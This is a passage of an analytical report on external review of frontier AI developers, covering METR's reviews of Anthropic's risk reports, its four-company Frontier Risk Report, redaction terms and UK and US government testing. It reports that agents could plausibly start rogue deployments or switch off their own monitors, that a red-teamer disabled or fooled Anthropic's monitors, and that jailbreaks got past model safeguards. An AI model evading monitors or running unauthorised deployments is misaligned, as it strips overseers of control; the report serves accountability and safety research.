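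After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one already resolved in private correspondence from its review. Unlike in the pilot, METR listed all nine removed issues and published both versions of the review. METR (2026) recommends the February version, which assesses the report as METR first received it. Readers can compare the two versions to see which criticisms Anthropic responded to, and that METR still considered its two main objections unanswered.

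Anthropic had considerable control over what METR published. The two had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information, though METR could say if this happened. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR accepted this while the process was a pilot, but said it wanted companies' rights to be limited to redactions in future. METR could say throughout that a review was under way, which gave it some protection because people would have noticed if the review never came out.

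### A section with no redactions

On 8 May 2026, METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. If AI systems took over AI researchers' work, progress could become so fast that other dangers would arise before anyone had prepared for them.

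This section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see. A reader who looked only for redactions might have concluded that nothing was missing. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic drew on internal tests and monitoring of the pace of AI progress, and on a staff survey whose results the section summarised. METR again did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying material private.

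Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

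METR received the survey questions and found several problems with them. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would both have chosen this answer, so 16 such answers could not show that the risk was *very* low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in a percentage. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might have nudged people towards lower answers.

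Anthropic reported a unanimous result after asking five of the 16 employees, who had at first given a more worrying answer, to clarify what they meant. It did not ask the same of the 11 who had given the reassuring answer. The model report for Opus 4.6 had disclosed the five initial answers, but not that one of the five never directly gave a new one, which METR learned from Anthropic. Anthropic considered that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that it was inaccurate to say that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. After the follow-up, 15 had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

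One missing answer out of 16 makes little difference to the risk, but the error made the published summary more reassuring than the private evidence, and readers of the public version could not have discovered it. This is the clearest case in the reviews of an outsider finding a mismatch between a public statement and the private evidence. METR found the section's other summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with what Anthropic had shown it, although it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

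In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. One problem was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems carried out all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

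METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would have demanded much more information and might have called some of its objections critical, meaning serious enough to justify rejecting the main conclusion.

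This publicly answered whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and Anthropic again could have vetoed it but did not. Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's tests, but METR's own tests partly make up for this, because they measure some of the same abilities with different tasks and METR has published its method for estimating time horizons. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the staff survey, though readers who know its questions can now see that a rerun would prove little.

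As before, METR wrote two versions of its review and recommends the original. The updated version omits the objection about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR therefore states in that version that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, so someone who read only that version might miss the error unless they reached the appendix.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

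METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

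Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which a team from METR would have "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review under the earlier terms and did not have this access.

The review that followed on 5 November was part of what METR calls a high-access assessment. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's post, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low and thought it plausible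 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers most need an outside reviewer for findings like the second one. A company has an interest in concluding that its models are still below a threshold, and nearly all the evidence on how much AI is speeding up the company's research is internal. But the finding came almost four months after the date it concerned, so it was of little use to anyone deciding in July what to do about those models.

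### Anthropic's written rules

The reviews began as an experiment, and Anthropic has since written much of the procedure into its voluntary safety policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months with as few redactions as possible.

Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting: to obey the law or a contract, to protect intellectual property and other confidential business information, to avoid helping people cause harm, and to protect personal privacy. The policy also allows other reasons. In a risk report written under version 3, Anthropic set a somewhat tougher standard for commercial information, saying it would withhold such information only if the public benefit did not justify disclosing it.

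Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction and to try to give a brief reason, which will often be very general. It will also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

Anthropic must arrange an external review if the company's oversight trust asks for one. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

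A model is *highly capable* if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR and Anthropic agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, so this rule would probably not have required METR's review of that model.

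A report is *significantly redacted* if the redactions prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who runs the policy) or the trust can make that judgement. Read literally, the definition does not cover a report like the one METR reviewed in May, which had no redactions for METR to judge but relied on private evidence. Anthropic could argue that the rule did not apply to a future report on a highly capable model if it were written the same way.

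When a review is compulsory, these rules apply:

- *Choice of reviewer.* Anthropic chooses, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. The reviewer must have relevant expertise and reasons to be candid. It may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.
- *Access.* The reviewer sees the report within a week of the board and the trust. Anthropic may remove only what the law requires, or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights, and may divide the sections among several reviewers.
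- *Content.* The reviewer assesses the information, the reasoning, its own disagreements with the report and ways to reduce the risk. It also applies the four redaction tests from the pilot, with the materiality test still limited to disagreements.
- *Publication.* Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer may not reveal confidential information but is otherwise free to publish, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

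The publication rule is more favorable to reviewers than the terms METR had worked under. Anthropic still held a veto over the October review, three months after version 3.4 took effect, although that review may not have counted as a full external review under the policy. The 30-day target is also ambitious, since METR took 29 days to publish its review of Opus 4.6 but 69 days for the pilot and 63 for the May review.

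The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, gained new powers in version 3.2, on 29 April, according to Anthropic's version notes (2026). It can now request an external review of a risk report, approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and expect regular briefings. The power to request reviews could make up for the narrowness of the two conditions, because it covers all or part of any risk report, however capable the model and however few the redactions. But Anthropic may carry out such a review in private, so the public might learn nothing from it even though the trust would learn more.

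### Supporters and critics

Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. It instead lets evaluators see those details and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic admits in the policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this.

METR's reviews support this argument. METR corrected a claim about training, revealed that a survey had been misreported, and publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer and did not use its veto, which suggests that it wanted more than a friendly endorsement.

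Critics think Anthropic should be under more obligation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed two parts of that report anyway, but has published no review of the part on biological and chemical weapons. It did not review the equivalent sections of the February report either, so readers cannot assume that METR's agreement covers those risks.

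Another criticism concerns what Anthropic would do after a bad review. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that version 3 of the policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

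That disagreement affects how much the reviews can achieve. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and a reviewer who finds it inadequate cannot block or delay anything. In May, METR expected its criticism to lead to a correction of the text about the survey. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months by then, so METR did not have to decide whether inadequate evidence should have kept it off the market.

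## METR's assessment of four companies and the terms they agreed to

On 19 May 2026, METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, which runs to more than 300 pages and draws on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company could veto the report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews that METR published in early May and October that year. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which helped METR negotiate the agreements with the companies, calls the report the first independent, cross-industry assessment of the risk of losing control of advanced AI agents (models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves).

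The companies kept other kinds of control, which METR disclosed in a footnote to its executive summary.

### From private access to a public report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out the plan to assess each company as a whole, repeat the assessment periodically, and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Outside assessments usually cover a single model at its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for detecting misalignment. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, so a check at release can come too late.

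The pilot covered the month from 16 February to 16 March 2026. As METR describes it, the process had four steps:

1. *Access.* Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. It also gave METR non-public information about the models' abilities, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. *Private reports.* METR wrote a separate report for each company.
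3. *Approval of facts.* Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish. It could have a fact removed, or let METR use it without the company's name.
4. *Public report.* METR wrote the report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It did not ask for their approval, but it did make minor corrections and add some information after they commented.

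METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

METR tested the internal models itself, so readers do not have to trust the companies' account of those results. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Outsiders could try to repeat METR's tests on public models, but they have no access to the internal ones.

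Other evidence came only from the companies, including reports of incidents and descriptions of their monitoring. METR thought that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. A company could say this honestly and still have done so by accident. Anthropic had already had to revise a similar claim during METR's pilot review.

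Holding the secrets of four competitors also makes METR an attractive target. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved learn about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August 2026 METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents show why a company might limit what it shares.

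### What METR gave up for access

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this was one reason the terms let companies leave silently. It says this also led it to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions during the project.

METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Although cutting such claims is ordinary good editing, METR listed these omissions among the effects of its relationships, which suggests it might have been less accommodating to a company whose cooperation it did not need.

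METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models, so most of this pressure probably comes from its need for access. A commenter on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. The companies do benefit, because an outside assessment is more credible than their own, but any of them could have withdrawn and still sold its models.

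METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris classes the report as one designed to make such comparisons very hard. He says comparisons are useful for pressing companies to behave better, but they give a company more to lose by sharing private information.

How much readers lose when a company isn't named depends on what they want to know. If they learn only that agents at "one of the four companies" could switch off their own monitors, those estimating the overall danger have most of what they need. But a regulator doesn't know which company to call, and a customer can only suspect all four. That company also has less reason to fix the problem quickly, because its three competitors share the blame.

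Anonymity also protected Anthropic less than the other companies, because Anthropic had allowed an additional test and METR included the findings in its May report under the company's name. In this separate project, which an Anthropic employee had proposed, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing its monitors. He disabled or fooled them with modest effort, although METR thought they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also uncovered new vulnerabilities, so readers of the May report would have been wrong to infer that only Anthropic had this problem.

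### The redaction summary statement

METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report to tell readers whether companies had removed anything that mattered to the evaluator's conclusions. In the May report, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participant.

If METR applied this properly, readers know where the important gaps are and can assume that the remaining redactions would not have changed METR's mind. This is more useful than a general assurance that METR had good access. Part of the reason is a distinction Shlegeris draws between publishing a fact that readers cannot check and publishing only a conclusion based on private facts. Shlegeris calls the second "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, and thinks the *Frontier Risk Report* did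 it only slightly, by not attributing some facts to particular companies. Readers still have to trust METR's facts, but they can often judge for themselves what follows from them.

The statement does not give the number of other redactions, their subjects or the companies that asked for them. METR marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It admits that companies removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that these removals did not lead to a note in the text or a "qualified" summary statement. Some of METR's claims were alarming and others reassuring, and readers cannot tell which lost support. They also cannot tell from the statement whether METR considered the missing details together, which matters because ten details that each make little difference might together be a good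 reason to change one's mind.

The statement also covers only information that METR had and could not publish, so it does not cover incidents that a company never mentioned to METR.

Nobody outside the arrangement compared the private reports with the public one. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it checked another organisation's redactions, but here it vouched for the completeness of its own report. The companies had a week to object and could have noticed if METR misrepresented what they had told it, but they had much less reason to complain about an omission that made them look better.

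METR has sometimes been more specific. For the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato listed what was redacted besides parts of the assurance checklist: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Readers still cannot verify that the redactions did not affect the conclusions, but they know what kind of material is missing. A similar list for the four companies, without their names, would probably have revealed little confidential information.

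### How a silent exit can distort the results

Each company could leave the pilot for any reason until it had approved publishing a non-public fact about itself. Since METR prepared the private reports before that stage, a company could apparently read its own assessment and then decide whether to stay. METR would not announce that a company had left.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Five companies join an assessment, and the evaluator privately estimates each one's chance of a serious incident in the next year: 1% for company A, 2% for B, 3% for C, 6% for D and 18% for E. Company E leaves after reading its private report.

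| Published result | If all five stay | If E leaves silently |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk per company | 6% | 3% |
| Risk at the worst company | 18% | 6% |
| Chance of an incident at one or more companies, if incidents are independent | 27% | 12% |

Every figure in the right-hand column is correct for the four remaining companies. But a reader who takes these figures as typical of the industry will think the industry is much safer than it is, and will not know to correct for this. A redaction summary statement would not help, because it covers only the participants.

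If exits were announced, readers would suspect that a company that left after seeing its results had something to hide. Suppose company D also considers leaving. If readers know that both D and E have left, and correctly guess that their average risk is 12%, D looks twice as dangerous as it is. It would do better to stay and let the evaluator publish 6%. If exits are silent, D can leave without arousing suspicion, and the published average falls to 2%.

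Still, the option to leave may have produced a better report than METR could have written without it. If D and E would join only if they could leave silently, a stricter agreement would leave the evaluator with A, B and C, and the same 2% average. With the option to leave, D might join and decide to stay. E might still leave, but it would have a private report that could help it fix its problems. This argument is reasonable for a first attempt, when companies did not know what they were agreeing to, but less persuasive once governments or customers rely on the results. One compromise would be to publish the number of companies that left but not their names.

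METR's account gives no sign that a fifth company took part in the spring of 2026 and withdrew, but under these terms readers would see the same four names even if one had.

If evaluators give their best guess about what a company withholds, a company with bad news gains by hiding it. They could instead assume the worst, but Shlegeris points out that people who know the company better may then stop taking them seriously. For example, AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the scores less credible.

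### Earlier contracts and the companies' reasons

The May terms look weak beside those of a financial audit, but they gave METR considerably more freedom than it had at first. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its earliest evaluations under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings outside the companies. Later arrangements let METR publish, but it had to submit certain reports to the company for review and approval.

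| METR's work | Could a company block publication? | What could a company remove? | What could METR tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest evaluations | METR had no right to publish | Not applicable | Nothing |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No, but it could leave silently before approving any facts | Non-public facts about itself | METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
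| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review | Anthropic had made none |
| Assessment of Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Apparently not | Any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |

The October review still had the older terms, which Jurkovic and colleagues expected to change.

Companies have understandable reasons for wanting some control. Anthropic cites commercial and safety concerns, and an evaluator may also misunderstand an internal system and publish a mistake.

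These reasons justify letting a company redact particular facts and comment on a draft, but not letting it veto the whole report. If a company can already redact its secrets, a veto would only add the power to block the rest of the report, including the evaluator's opinion. In May the companies had one week to point out errors. METR corrected some minor ones but gave no one the power to stop publication.

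### Changes since the pilot

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026. As of 5 December, its front page did not list a second assessment, so the follow-up has not yet produced new terms. On that page, METR describes its earlier partnerships as pilots and refers readers to its current principles for working with companies.

METR has obtained clearer terms when working with Anthropic alone. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR now has an explicit right to tell readers when this happens and whether it matters to the findings.

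The new right mattered almost immediately. The redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. METR could publish the conclusions freely. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, but it may also be a safety reason if faster progress elsewhere would increase the danger. Readers who cannot see the evidence cannot judge how much each reason mattered.

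METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret it. Publishing it would have been especially useful because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

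Better access for the evaluator had not given the public a clear view of the evidence. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigations should aim to provide that view. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, accepts that readers must trust an evaluator not to lie, but does not think they should have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, rival companies can learn which safety methods work, outside scientists can join the debate, and everyone can tell which evaluators are good. She also thinks that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

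Cotra accepts that redactions will make complete openness impossible. She gives the example of METR's August 2026 report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code, but she thought a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic are in a much worse position, although METR's redaction summary makes this clear.

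It is uncertain whether Google, Meta and OpenAI would accept the same disclosure rule in a second joint assessment, or whether METR would again let them leave silently. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor and what the public should see.

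## Confidential testing by the British and American government institutes

METR has access to unreleased models only for as long as the companies allow it. Two government institutes also rely on companies' voluntary cooperation for similar access, but they can call on intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons scientists as well. They are UK AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of NIST in the US Commerce Department. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. Neither institute is a regulator or can stop a company from releasing a model.

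### What developers hand over

CAISI tests models before and after public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026), developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

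UK AISI works in much the same way. OpenAI describes cyber tests in which the institute turned off the classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests) and left internet access on so that the model could find its own tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI lists one of these tests among several incidents that occurred during outside evaluations of its models. Sharing an unprotected model evidently carries risks, even when the recipient is a government.

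Both governments have announced agreements with developers:

| Institute | Company | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Announced August 2024, since renegotiated |
| CAISSI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Announced May 2026 |
| UK AISI | Anthropic | Government memorandum of February 2025 |
| UK AISI | OpenAI | Government memorandum of July 2025 |
| UK AISI | Google DeepMind | Government memorandum of December 2025 |

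All of these agreements appear to be in force in late 2026. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported in May that CAISI had renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. There is no sign that any of the five companies has withdrawn since then. The British memorandums are not legally binding. They cover investment and the use of AI in public services as well as security, and they do not specify what UK AISI may publish about a particular model.

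In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, the institute said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It would publish a selection of results, leaving out anything proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. It also did not want anyone to treat its tests as a stamp of approval.

The American terms are harder to determine. NIST lists the purposes of its agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. It does not list informing the public. CAISI may well have the right to publish some of what it finds, but NIST's release does not commit it to do so.

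### A reporting duty that lasted 15 months

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required American developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government how they protected the model weights and how the models had done in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 a Commerce Department bureau proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

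The public would have learned little from these reports, because the same law lets companies ask for confidential treatment. The revocation mattered more to the government, which lost its right to see unflattering results. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can send a model late or not at all.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed their voluntary agreements in August 2024, while the duty was still in force. The American and British institutes then tested one model from each company before its release and published joint reports. The first report, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. American testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The second, in December, covered OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best of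 the earlier models tested.

Those reports gave readers scores, comparisons and at least one finding that a developer would not have chosen to publicize. Government testing of some other models has given readers much less.

### A full report by the institute

UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra discloses about as much as a reader can currently hope for. It describes the test on a simulated corporate network, or cyber range, called Zero Energy. Constantin reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the institute had planted a weak path for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security controls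 and no deliberate way in.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, however, is far too large to be luck. The institute also found that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen before in its ranges.

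It also disclosed that the test conditions were easier than those an attacker might face at a real company, which made the result look worse. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute disclosed its own error, which is a good sign, and a developer's model report might not have mentioned it.

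UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets after being told only the goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second, but much weaker evidence for the first, because it is a single simulated network rather than many real systems.

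Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had said only that its preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level. The institute's demonstration removed some of that uncertainty. But the institute was confirming a high danger rating, and companies usually gain more from a low one, although a frightening rating can also be good advertising. UK AISI's method would face a harder test if a developer claimed that its model was below the threshold and the institute found otherwise.

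The report does not establish how much of this ability customers can use. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 therefore got past the model's refusals, although other safeguards might have caught it. The Zero Energy runs cannot confirm OpenAI's figure because the safeguards were off.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its results about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. It has also published results on other models, including Claude Mythos Preview in April. Its public evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, covered safeguards as well as hacking ability. Zero Energy has so far produced results only for OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test models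 from other developers.

### A few lines in the developer's model report

More often, readers learn of government testing from the developer. In a short passage of its August 2025 model report for GPT-5, OpenAI said it had given early access to UK AISI and, under a newly updated agreement, to CAISI. Both tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards. UK AISI also received non-public material, including the design of OpenAI's monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitors' chains of thought.

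OpenAI then reported one set of UK AISI's findings. Several jailbreaks overcame the model's own refusals, but OpenAI's monitors flagged the resulting output. One jailbreak got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was fixing it, and argued that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off many alerts and lost their account.

This is useful, and not very flattering to OpenAI. But the passage gives no results from the tests of biological, chemical or cyber ability, which were presumably the main reason for involving two governments. Readers cannot tell whether the institutes found nothing notable, agreed with OpenAI's own scores, or disagreed and said so privately. OpenAI also worded the passage, so although its reassuring point about alerts and banned accounts may be right, it is not clear whether UK AISI agrees.

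Under the STREAM standard, such a passage would not count as an attestation for any particular missing detail. It confirms that OpenAI shared certain kinds of material and contains no statement from either institute.

### A bare statement: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model report. It published a short report 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a longer document with the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. This document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether a government had tested the model.

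In August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK published the letter. The signatories objected to the delay and to Google not saying who had done the testing. They considered the second a breach of the companies' promise in Seoul to explain the part outsiders play in assessing risk.

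Google DeepMind told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It said Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also said that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. It named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. In early April a Google executive had said that there was no report yet because the model was experimental, and that Google had already run safety tests. But by then Google had offered the model to everyone who used its free service. If a company can call a product used by millions an experiment, it can postpone the safety report indefinitely.

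Google told *Time* that UK AISI had tested the model, but not which dangers the institute had looked for, whether the safeguards were on during the tests, or what it had found. It disclosed the testing five months late, and only because politicians and journalists had asked. The phrase "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" also suggests that the institute was satisfied, which Google did not claim.

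The five questions bring out how far apart these three cases are:

| What a reader can check | UK AISI on the Astra models | OpenAI on GPT-5 | Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the withholding marked? | The institute discloses the main limits, but could omit others unnoticed | No notice that ability results are missing | No |
| Is the public version faithful to the full one? | The tester wrote it | Only OpenAI and the institutes can compare | There is no account to compare |
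| Were the tests run as described? | The tester admits its own setup error | Readers learn the subjects of the tests but hardly anything about the methods | Readers have no description |
| Do they support the conclusion? | Yes, for a hardened network without defenders | For safeguards, partly | Google gives no finding |
| Can an outsider repeat them? | Only with the range and a model with its safeguards off | No | No |

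CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations belongs in the same category as the Gemini statement, even though it comes from the government, because NIST did not name the models or describe the results in its release.

### What only a government can test

Private evaluators can do much of what the institutes do, and METR has had deeper access to Anthropic than most governments are likely to get. In a few fields, though, the knowledge needed to write a good test is secret.

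Nuclear weapons are the obvious case, because American law treats much information about their design as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company without cleared staff cannot hold a realistic set of questions or safely check whether its model's answers are right. In its May 2025 model report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it did not run its own nuclear and radiological tests, and that it had worked since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Anthropic added that it does not publish the results.

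Some of what the agency knows can still reach the company's products. As Anthropic described it in August 2025, the work went roughly like this:

1. NNSA specialists tested Claude models over about a year.
2. They gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactors.
3. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations of both kinds.
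4. It built a classifier and tried it on them. The classifier caught about 95% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms.

The company could act on the agency's expertise without receiving the underlying secrets, and the public got a figure for the filter. The public did not learn how much the model could help a weapons programme without the filter, which would show how badly the filter is needed. There is a good argument for secrecy, since readers could learn some weapons design from a published list of correct and incorrect answers. A one-line verdict from the agency on whether the model exceeded what a person could learn from open sources would reveal far less, though even that might help a hostile state decide whether the model was worth stealing.

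Cyber testing is less secretive, but government knowledge matters there too. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and sees attacks that companies never publicise. It can also act on the institute's findings. After the Zero Energy result, it told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. People who run company networks could benefit from that warning without being able to check the test.

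### Why a records request may fail

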